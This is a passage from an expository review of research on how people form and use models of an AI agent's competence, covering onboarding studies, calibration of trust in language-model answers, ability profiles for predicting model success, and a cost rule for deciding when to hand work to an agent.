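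Another 50 people had no lesson but could see the agent's answers during the test. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely answers matched the correct ones. The agent alone scored 46.7, because it answered 7 of the 15 questions correctly.

| | All taught | Taught, accurate rules | Taught, inaccurate rules | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
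| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they handed to the agent | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

Of the 50 people taught, 25 wrote accurate rules of the form "the AI is good at this topic". Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the region was about musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate rules scored about nine points higher than the rest, a significant difference.

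Overall, the lesson gave no clear advantage over no lesson, but the people without a lesson could see the agent's answers and reject those that looked wrong. The third group is a fairer comparison because its 50 members, like the people given the lesson, couldn't see the agent's answers. Their own lesson was built with LIME, a method that highlights the words behind a prediction. Only 14 of them wrote accurate rules, and the group scored 52.9.

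Most of the advantage of people with accurate rules came from questions they answered themselves, so it is weak evidence that the rules made them better at using the agent. According to calculations from the published averages, people with accurate rules handed over about 61% of the questions the agent would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong, compared with about 63% and 55% for people with inaccurate rules. Someone who followed the accurate rules perfectly would have handed over nearly all of the questions the agent would get right and hardly any of the others. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often didn't follow their own rules. Careful readers may also have been better both at finding the rules and at answering the questions, which would produce much the same pattern.

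The experiment also didn't test the most distinctive part of the method, which is tailoring the lesson to people's habits and mistakes. The algorithm chose the nine examples without any information about either.

### Descriptions that appear beside the case

Cabrera and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and showed each one only when it applied. A person looking at a picture of a woodpecker, for example, might read that the AI often confuses two species. This tests whether knowing about a weakness helps when people don't have to remember the description or recognise when it is relevant, so it isn't strictly onboarding.

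They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI, and 25 had both the AI and the descriptions. The AI was a set of prepared answers with fixed error rates. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another. They told everyone with the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the cases shown.

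People given the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone when judging reviews (by 6 to 22 points, allowing for chance) and birds (by 0 to 16 points). They did no better on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with having the AI alone. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a five-point improvement.

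The descriptions helped most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse there than people working alone, and the descriptions removed this harm. The other five weak groups showed no significant differences.

For reviews, the descriptions gave an accuracy figure, such as 20% for "this type of instance". People who saw the descriptions still scored below the AI's 73%, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they didn't know what to do with the figure. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews. The descriptions might have helped more if they had advised people to choose the opposite answer.

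Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that descriptions made people rely more on the AI where it was strong, which makes sense because a person who knows where the errors are has less reason to worry about other cases. But for ordinary cases, they report significant differences only in comparison with people working alone, not with people who had the AI but no descriptions. Ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't change significantly either.

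### Tutorials on the task itself

A lesson can also teach the patterns an agent has learned, so that people can apply them or notice when one is misleading. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) built tutorials from a real classifier that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. For example, the classifier had learned that fake reviews often mention Chicago, perhaps because people who invent a stay name the city, while real guests mention specific places in it.

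In the first experiment, 480 online workers received one of five tutorials or none, then judged 20 reviews without help. The tutorials contained written guidelines, ten examples with the important words highlighted, or both. People were right about 60% of the time after a tutorial. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no tutorial, and carefully selected examples were no better than random ones. About 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, although they were no more accurate than the others.

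In a second experiment, another 480 people all received the combined tutorial. Those who also saw the important words highlighted during the test, in different colours for signs of real and fake reviews, were right more than 70% of the time. The highlighting therefore improved accuracy more than the tutorial had.

These tutorials taught people to judge reviews rather than the classifier. The classifier happened to be right on all ten examples, so nobody could have learned from them where it fails. The examples came from its training data, where it made fewer mistakes. To teach people an agent's weaknesses, a developer has to look for errors on new cases and include some of them in the tutorial.

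People may also need practice working with an agent. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, studied people learning an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Early guidance on using the partner's help led to more robust teamwork than letting people learn at their own pace.

### Warning people about a known limit

A developer may know that an agent is fragile without knowing which cases it will get wrong. In their preregistered skin-cancer study, Ventura and colleagues tested whether a general warning that an agent is fragile helps people. The 418 participants each judged a real classifier's output on 15 images. Each image came with a melanoma score, a map of the areas that influenced that score, and a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the classifier.

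Everyone learned how to read these outputs and then received one of five introductions:

| Introduction | What it added |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly can greatly change the prediction |

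People then rated their trust and the likely accuracy of each prediction in one of the five sets of cases. Each set included correct and incorrect predictions for both melanomas and harmless moles.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and six benchmarks, such as the classifier's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. Only the limitations introduction had an effect they consider reliable, and only on case-by-case ratings. Compared with the low-information group, it made a significant difference on three of the six benchmarks when participants rated trust and on four when they estimated accuracy. On the general trust questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' general tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference.

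The effect may not come from the warning. People in the limitations group had also seen two examples that the low-information group hadn't, and they didn't differ significantly from the full-disclosure group, whose introduction was the same apart from the warning. They also rated the predictions about six points higher on a 100-point scale than the low-information group did, so information about the classifier's weaknesses had, if anything, made people more trusting. That can improve calibration if people's ratings were too low to begin with. But because the analysis compared average ratings with the benchmarks, it can't show whether people had learned to tell wrong predictions from correct ones.

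On average, the set of cases explained 31% of the variance in calibration for trust ratings and 33% for accuracy estimates, while the introduction added about 3% to each. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

Part of the difference probably comes from how calibration is measured. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70, and the classifier is right on 60% of one set and 73% of another. People who saw the first set are 10 points off and people who saw the second are 3 points off, so the set explains all the variance in calibration even though nobody noticed any difference. In the trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variance and the introduction a further 5.4%. People's experience of the predictions may still have mattered more than the introduction, but by much less than the calibration figures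 suggest.

Ventura and colleagues also expected people to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but found no sign of this. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had only indirect clues to learn from, such as a high melanoma score next to a low reliability score. In the assembly-line game, players learned where Marvin erred because they could see its mistakes. The skin-cancer study is closer to using a skin-check app at home, where people may not get a diagnosis for weeks, if ever. Its result therefore doesn't show that people fail to learn from experience when they get feedback.

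Even the finding of no improvement is indirect, because the researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of calibration over time. They report only the change in average trust, which fell by about 0.2 points per case. This decline was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions.

### A region people can recognise

A general warning gives people a reason to rely on an agent less but doesn't help them choose where to do so. In the first section's example, overriding a third of the answers at random lowers accuracy from 80% to 76.7%, while overriding the agent only on type B raises it to 86.7%.

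People get that gain only if they can tell the types apart. Mistaking a type A case for type B replaces the agent's 95% accuracy with the person's 70%. A vague description of a real weakness can therefore make people less accurate. Someone who recognises every type B case but also mistakes more than two fifths of type A cases for type B will do worse than if they had accepted all of the agent's answers.

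The experiments are consistent with this argument. The woodpecker description identified a specific confusion, appeared exactly when it applied, and prevented a harm. The skin-cancer warning described a real weakness, but people couldn't tell from it which of the 15 predictions to doubt. This contrast is weak evidence, though, because the studies differ in many other ways. A better test would use the same agent for everyone and give some people a general warning and others a description of a region.

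Naming the region isn't always enough, either. In an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, half of the people taught couldn't put a simple topic into words, and many who could didn't act on it. When IntegrAI later generated the rules for people, they found an improvement on traffic lights but none on exam questions.

Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people a language model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors but didn't make them more accurate when they worked with the model. A person may know that the model will probably get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it. Experimenters should therefore measure both how well people predict the model's errors and how accurate they are when working with it. A lesson that doesn't improve people's predictions needs rewriting, but one that improves only their predictions may still be useful to people who can do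 the task themselves or pass it to someone else.

### Whether the lesson lasts

There is little evidence about how long this knowledge lasts. Mozannar, Cabrera, Lai, Ventura and their colleagues all tested people in the same session as the lesson, and Mozannar's and Cabrera's teams kept the lesson or the descriptions on the screen. Before their main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 students use the tutorials. Those who had read the six guidelines remembered a couple of them a few minutes later, and some complained that there were too many to remember.

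Lai and colleagues also tried repeating important words at intervals across the examples, because education research shows that spaced repetition helps people remember for longer. It had no advantage in their experiment, but they tested people minutes after the lesson, so we can't tell whether it would have helped them remember more a month later.

Experience could also undo a correct lesson. Suppose someone learns that an agent is right only half the time on a rare type of case, and then sees it get the first three right. This happens one time in eight, and the person may reasonably start to doubt what they were taught. If the lesson included the number of errors it was based on, they would have some idea of how much weight to give three cases.

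A lesson can also become wrong when the developer updates the agent. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, so that people don't have to discover the changes through mistakes. People would then have to unlearn the old lesson and learn the new one, which is easier if the descriptions appear beside the cases than if people have memorised them.

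## Competence models of general-purpose language models

A developer who knows that a bird classifier confuses two woodpeckers can write this down and issue a new description after each update, because the classifier does only one task. A general-purpose language model may be used to summarise a doctor's notes, correct a computer program and do much else. For most of the tasks people give it, no test set exists from which anyone could learn its error rate.

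*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists other obstacles. A model's output depends on how the user words the request, and the same request can produce different outputs. The error boundary from the first section returns true or false for one input and one output. If an input can lead to many outputs, the input alone determines at most how often the model succeeds. Even with randomness switched off, an agent that uses tools may act differently on each run because its actions change its surroundings. Success is also harder to define, since an agent can fix a bug but break compatibility with older software, leave the tests out of date or open a security hole.

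A language model's strengths don't match what people find easy. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) gives the example of models that write good poems in Spanish but fail when the poem must have exactly 25 words. A person who can write a poem can count its words, so the failure is surprising. The paper also cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked faster and better with GPT-4 on tasks it could do, but did worse than consultants without it on a task beyond its abilities.

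Such failures are hard to notice from the writing, because a language model's wrong answers can be as polished as its right ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) points out that a novice's unaided essay usually reads like a novice's work, so readers reasonably treat polish as a sign of competence.

### How people generalise from one answer to another

Nobody can test a language model on every question, so people see a few answers and infer how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly after seeing its response to another question $x'$.

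A better model can give worse results if people generalise wrongly from its answers. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model answers all arithmetic questions correctly and no others. A second also answers all multivariable calculus questions correctly, but none on easier single-variable calculus. A user may well give the first model only arithmetic questions and the second all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model correctly answers every question it is given, and the second only 67%. The user gets twice as many right answers from the second model, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

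Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Each did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (22 tasks chosen to be difficult for language models).

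Most random pairs did not change anyone's estimates. For example, people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small early language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions.

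They tested the final version on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the text of the questions. But two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of the program's own predictions and the rest from the bottom 1%. Because the test left out all the pairs in between, 0.81 probably overstates how predictable people are on ordinary pairs.

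BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a language model's errors than from its successes. On random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. A right answer to a simple question about colours hardly affects how well people expect the language model to do in chemistry, but a wrong answer lowers their expectations.

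Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the real performance of eight language models. If $y$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's belief, the score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. Each model's average score was divided by the highest it could have reached. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, not new answers from people.

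| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models for questions the models can't answer.

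At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average of $1-b$ over a model's wrong answers. People's estimated confidence in wrong answers was therefore a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4, and at most a few points higher for GPT-4. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes nearly all the credit for making fewer mistakes. A user who demands 99% certainty would hardly ever rely on a model they were about 60% confident in. The scores suggest that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models, but they don't show that a cautious user would be safer with Alpaca.

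Some of these mistakes would surprise almost anyone. Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic sum. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions in one puzzle but lost track of them in another with nearly the same wording.

### The model's confidence and people's confidence in it

Once users see a model's answer, they can judge its reliability from the explanation instead of only guessing from earlier questions, but they usually can't see any measure of the model's own confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured the difference this makes in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

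For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short answers to trivia questions, they prompted the model again to judge whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true". The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The first 122 saw the explanations the models produced by default.

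| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People who read the explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

By the bell-curve formula from the first section, the model's AUC of 0.75 means that its average confidence was 0.95 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People's AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a difference of 0.32. The explanations therefore conveyed only a small part of the information in the model's own probabilities.

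People also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Participants had no way to know that the questions were unusually difficult. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's confidence was tested on the same questions.

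The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right (the average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest). Length seems to raise confidence in every answer, much as the mere presence of an explanation may do.

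People's estimates rose as the wording became more confident, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct from incorrect answers, although a calibration gap remained. This is a simulation from existing answers, so it doesn't show how people would react over time to a model whose wording they had learned to trust.

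Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On the exam questions, people could replace the model's answer with their own, but they kept it 82% of the time. When they changed it, their answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. Few of them knew the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not clearly better than the rest at judging whether GPT-3.5's answers were right (AUC 0.60 versus 0.58).

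### Ability profiles

A program can learn where a language model fails from its record, as with the error trees described earlier, but a tree that splits cases by age and education is no use for questions about chemistry. A predictor for a general-purpose model needs features that apply to any task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, constructed 18 scales for this purpose:

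| Group | What the scales measure |
|---|---|
| Cognitive demands (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming new concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, recognising what one does and doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday life |
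| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the task is, and how long a competent person needs for it |

Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't require this) to 5 or more, and every level has a written description and three examples. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

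GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. This suggests that people can understand the scales, but it doesn't show that the ratings are correct, since nobody has an independent measure of a question's true demands.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions where no other demand is higher than the one being measured, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The method resembles the item response model that Kelly and colleagues fitted to people's guesses, where success depends on ability minus difficulty. In item response theory, researchers infer difficulty from how a group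 of test-takers did, so adding new models can change everyone's scores. Zhou and colleagues take difficulty from the written descriptions instead, so a model's ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The profile gives a simple prediction and a reason for it. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models. Each forest takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

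The forest's average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79), and its results fell much further on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned features of the wording that didn't carry over. The forest took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

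Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work written after its publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUC of predictions for those two models on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 in the preprint. If so, "accuracy" is misleading, because AUC isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

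On new benchmarks, the forest's AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models trained to reason step by step, where users now most need its predictions, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, answered 84% of the questions correctly and often succeeded even at level 5. Questions that a model nearly always answers correctly can't show where it fails, and o1 is now well behind the leading models. The scales have no upper limit, but researchers have to keep finding questions for the highest levels.

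### Weaknesses in plain language

A program can easily use eighteen numbers, but a person would find them hard to learn from. *EvalTree* (2025) turns a model's benchmark results into descriptions a person can read. A language model first writes a short description of the capability that each question tests. The method converts these descriptions into embeddings and clusters similar ones, then splits each cluster into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. The clusters form a tree, and a language model describes each cluster by summarising the descriptions below it. One branch might run from "mathematics" through "geometry" to "finding the area of overlapping circles". The method then calculates the tested model's accuracy on each cluster and lists the descriptions of those with low accuracy as the model's weaknesses.

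IntegrAI, the method behind the traffic-light rules, finds a region first and then describes it, so the description may not fit. Because *EvalTree* starts from descriptions, the questions in each group share something that can be put into words. But it forms the groups without looking at the errors, so a weakness that cuts across subjects may be spread over the whole tree and go unnoticed.

Precise descriptions also rest on less evidence. If a tree for a benchmark of 1,000 questions divides each group into five, the groups four levels down contain fewer than two questions on average. A user would learn more from "weak at geometry", based on 40 questions, than from a very specific weakness based on two. Stringham and colleagues taught people a language model's failure patterns and found that people who can anticipate errors may still be unable to correct them.

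### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Language models can also explain their own answers, and such an explanation might help a person predict how the model will handle similar questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test for this called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well, and the test checks whether it does.

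In their version, a language model writes several related questions, and people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each. If it doesn't, the question drops out. Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer a person infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the answer the model then gives. The explanation's precision is

$$\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right],$$

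the share of questions on which the two agree. A second measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions differ more from each other. An explanation about what humans eat covers more ground than one about a single sandwich.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there. The explanation was true and sensible, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

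A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped, because people might have predicted most of the answers without them. To test whether explanations help, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had human and language-model judges predict a model's answer to a changed question, first knowing only its original answer and then with its explanation as well. The changes included replacing a word ("a car" with "a sports car"), altering a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds"), reversing an assumption and adding context.

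Explanations improved predictions for both people and judges. A weaker judge improved by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted well without explanations. Reasoning the model wrote before answering helped almost exactly as much as justifications it wrote afterwards, even though the reasoning could have influenced the answer. For the weaker judge, the average gain was 30.2 points with reasoning and 31.5 with justifications.

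Some of the judges' gain may come from answering more often. The judges could decline to predict, and the weaker one scored 40.5% without explanations on the questions with added context. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so Hong and Roth presumably counted refusals as errors. Explanations could therefore raise the score by leading judges to guess instead of refusing, even if the judges learned nothing about the model. The newest model they asked for explanations was Llama 3.3, so the results may not hold for current systems, which often reason much longer before answering.

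Someone with a perfect score at predicting the model's answers would still need to know which answers are correct to have a competence model. For example, a person who correctly predicts that the model will answer "yes" for penguins must know that penguins can't fly to tell that the answer will be wrong. Self-explanations are therefore most useful to people who know the subject and want to judge how far to trust the model with routine work.

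### Whether a model can predict its own success

A model that could forecast its own failures would spare people much of this work. The probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study show that models contain useful information about which of their answers are right. Other methods give similar results. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Farquhar and colleagues found that it had an average AUC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

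To see what such values are worth, imagine a user who is willing to double-check a fifth of the right answers in order to catch as many wrong ones as possible. If confidence follows bell curves of equal spread, as in the first section, the share of wrong answers they catch depends only on the AUC:

| What the user goes by | AUC | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Their own impression of the explanation | 0.59–0.60 | 30–31% |
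| The model's own confidence | 0.75–0.78 | 54–60% |
| Zhou and colleagues' forest, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 71% |
| The same forest, new tasks | 0.81 | 66% |
| The same forest, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 54% |

The rows come from different models and questions, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. But going by a general impression catches only about 30% of the errors, when picking answers at random would catch 20%. Even in the best row, more than a quarter of the errors go uncaught.

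Users of a chat product can't normally see the model's internal probabilities, so the obvious substitute is to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is less accurate than the internal probabilities. Stated confidence may also be hard to compare between models. Koch describes a study by Qazi and colleagues of fact-checking in several languages, in which smaller models expressed more confidence than larger ones and were less accurate. Findings conflict on whether models can recognise questions that have no answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which they could, while Koch cites work on medical reasoning in which they often couldn't.

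These measures are also available only after the model has answered. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs a forecast before the work starts, and the forest provides one because it uses only the question.

An agent's chance of completing a task with many steps also depends on whether its mistakes are independent. Suppose it has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right. If its mistakes are independent, it completes 67% of tasks. If every mistake comes from misreading the request, which happens in one task out of 50 and ruins all 20 steps, it completes 98% of tasks, even though the confidence in each step is the same. An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it, or finish every step correctly and still fail a requirement that the user never mentioned.

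The robots that assessed their own proficiency avoided part of this problem by simulating the whole job many times. A language model that replies "90%" when asked about a long programming task has not run any such simulations. Letting it attempt the task several times in a copy of the user's files would measure its success rate, but only if something other than the agent's own opinion determines which attempts succeeded. Researchers could test a model's forecasts by asking for one before the job, one halfway through and one at the end, then comparing them with the outcomes of repeated runs. They should report AUC as well as average overconfidence, because a well-calibrated agent's forecasts may still not help users choose which jobs to give it.

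### What survives a new version

Between updates, a language model doesn't learn from its conversations, so what a user learns about a version stays roughly true until the provider changes the model or its hidden instructions. But those changes can be large. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions correctly and its later model o1 answered 84% correctly. So o1 must have correctly answered at least 73% of the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and a user's list of GPT-3.5's failures would have been mostly out of date for o1.

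When a language model is updated, the parts of its competence model that describe tasks can be reused. Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what each question demands remain valid for any future model, as do *EvalTree*'s groups of questions. The developer only has to run the new version on the same questions, recalculate its abilities or its accuracy on each group, and retrain the forest. Users also have to reset any confidence cutoff they rely on.

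Some patterns may also carry over from one model to another. In Zhou and colleagues' profiles, larger models mostly scored higher on abilities that depend on knowledge, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in small models. A user who switches to a smaller reasoning model could therefore expect a larger drop in factual knowledge than in logical reasoning. The profiles cover 15 models, none newer than early 2025, so this pattern needs checking on later ones.

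A person's own knowledge of the work also carries over to a new version of the model, including how serious a mistake would be, how to check an answer and how well they would do without help. Their knowledge of what the model gets right is much less reliable, because a more accurate version can fail on cases the old one handled, as in the experiments on incompatible updates. They can check by giving the new version a set of their own tasks that the old one did correctly. A set of 30 tasks has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure if the new version fails on 10% of such work, but only a 26% chance if it fails on 1%.

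## Using competence models to divide work between people and agents

Someone who has tried a new version of a language model on 30 of their own tasks still has to decide which tasks to give it, and its success rate alone isn't enough to decide this. They might reasonably hand over work that the agent does worse than they do, if its mistakes are easy to fix, or keep work that the agent does well, if they do it even better.

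### When to hand over a case

Let $p_A$ be the agent's chance of getting a case right and $p_H$ the person's own chance. The stakes $S$ are the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one. Doing the case costs the person effort $c$, and handing it over costs $k$, including any checking. The person can expect $p_A S - k$ from handing the case over and $p_H S - c$ from doing it, so they should hand it over when

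$$p_A - p_H > \frac{k-c}{S}.$$

The right-hand side is close to zero when the stakes are very high, so the case should go to whoever is more likely to get it right. At low stakes, the effort saved can outweigh a difference in competence.

On type B cases from the first section, the agent is right 50% of the time and the person 70%. Suppose a case takes the person 10 minutes, handing it over takes no time, and a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. Handing the case over saves 10 minutes and adds an average of $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ minutes of repairs, so the person should hand it over even though the agent is less accurate. If a mistake takes more than 50 minutes to fix, the person should keep the case.

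Checking takes effort but raises the success rate. Suppose a two-minute check catches 60% of the agent's errors and never rejects a right answer, and the person redoes the cases that fail. The final answer is right in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 71\%$ of cases and takes five minutes on average, so handing the case to the agent is now more accurate and faster than working alone. But this assumes that the person is as accurate as usual on the cases the agent gets wrong. If they are right on only 40% of those, the success rate falls to 62%, and they should do the case themselves if they would lose more than about an hour to a mistake.

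The rule needs two competence models, because $p_H$ matters as much as $p_A$. A robot's self-assessment, such as those Israelsen and colleagues compute, provides only $p_A$. Suppose the stakes are high and someone knows the example agent's two accuracies, 95% and 50%, exactly. If they believe they are right more than 95% of the time, they keep every case and get 70% right. If they believe they are right less than 50% of the time, they hand over every case and 80% are right. Any belief in between leads to the best result, 86.7%. A rough idea of their own accuracy is therefore enough here, but a large error leads to more wrong answers.

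### People misjudge themselves

People who do a task badly tend to overrate their performance the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether such people also rely too little on an AI. In the study, 249 people answered two batches of six multiple-choice logic questions. They answered each question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were right.

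People who overestimated their score relied significantly less on the AI. He et al. conclude that overrating oneself leads to underreliance, but part of the link could come from how they measured overestimation. People estimated their score after receiving advice. Someone who rejects good advice gets fewer answers right, so they are more likely to count as overestimating even if their estimate is the same as everyone else's. Asking people to estimate the score of their pre-advice answers would avoid this problem.

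Some participants also had a tutorial between the batches, in which they answered four questions and then learned the correct answers and why any wrong choice was wrong. This made their estimates of their own scores more accurate. People who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, although the paper describes this improvement as highly effective in one place and not statistically significant in another. People who had underrated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial, in both reliance and accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that these people began to feel superior to the AI after learning that they were better than they had thought.

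Chance may explain some of both changes. Someone who is unlucky on six questions is more likely to count as overrating themselves and will probably do better on the next six, while someone who is lucky will probably do worse.

Working with an agent can also make it harder for people to judge their own ability. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, on logic problems. In the first, help from a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers no longer overrated themselves more than strong ones. People can't tell from their score with help what they would have scored alone, which they need to know when deciding whether to hand a case to the agent.

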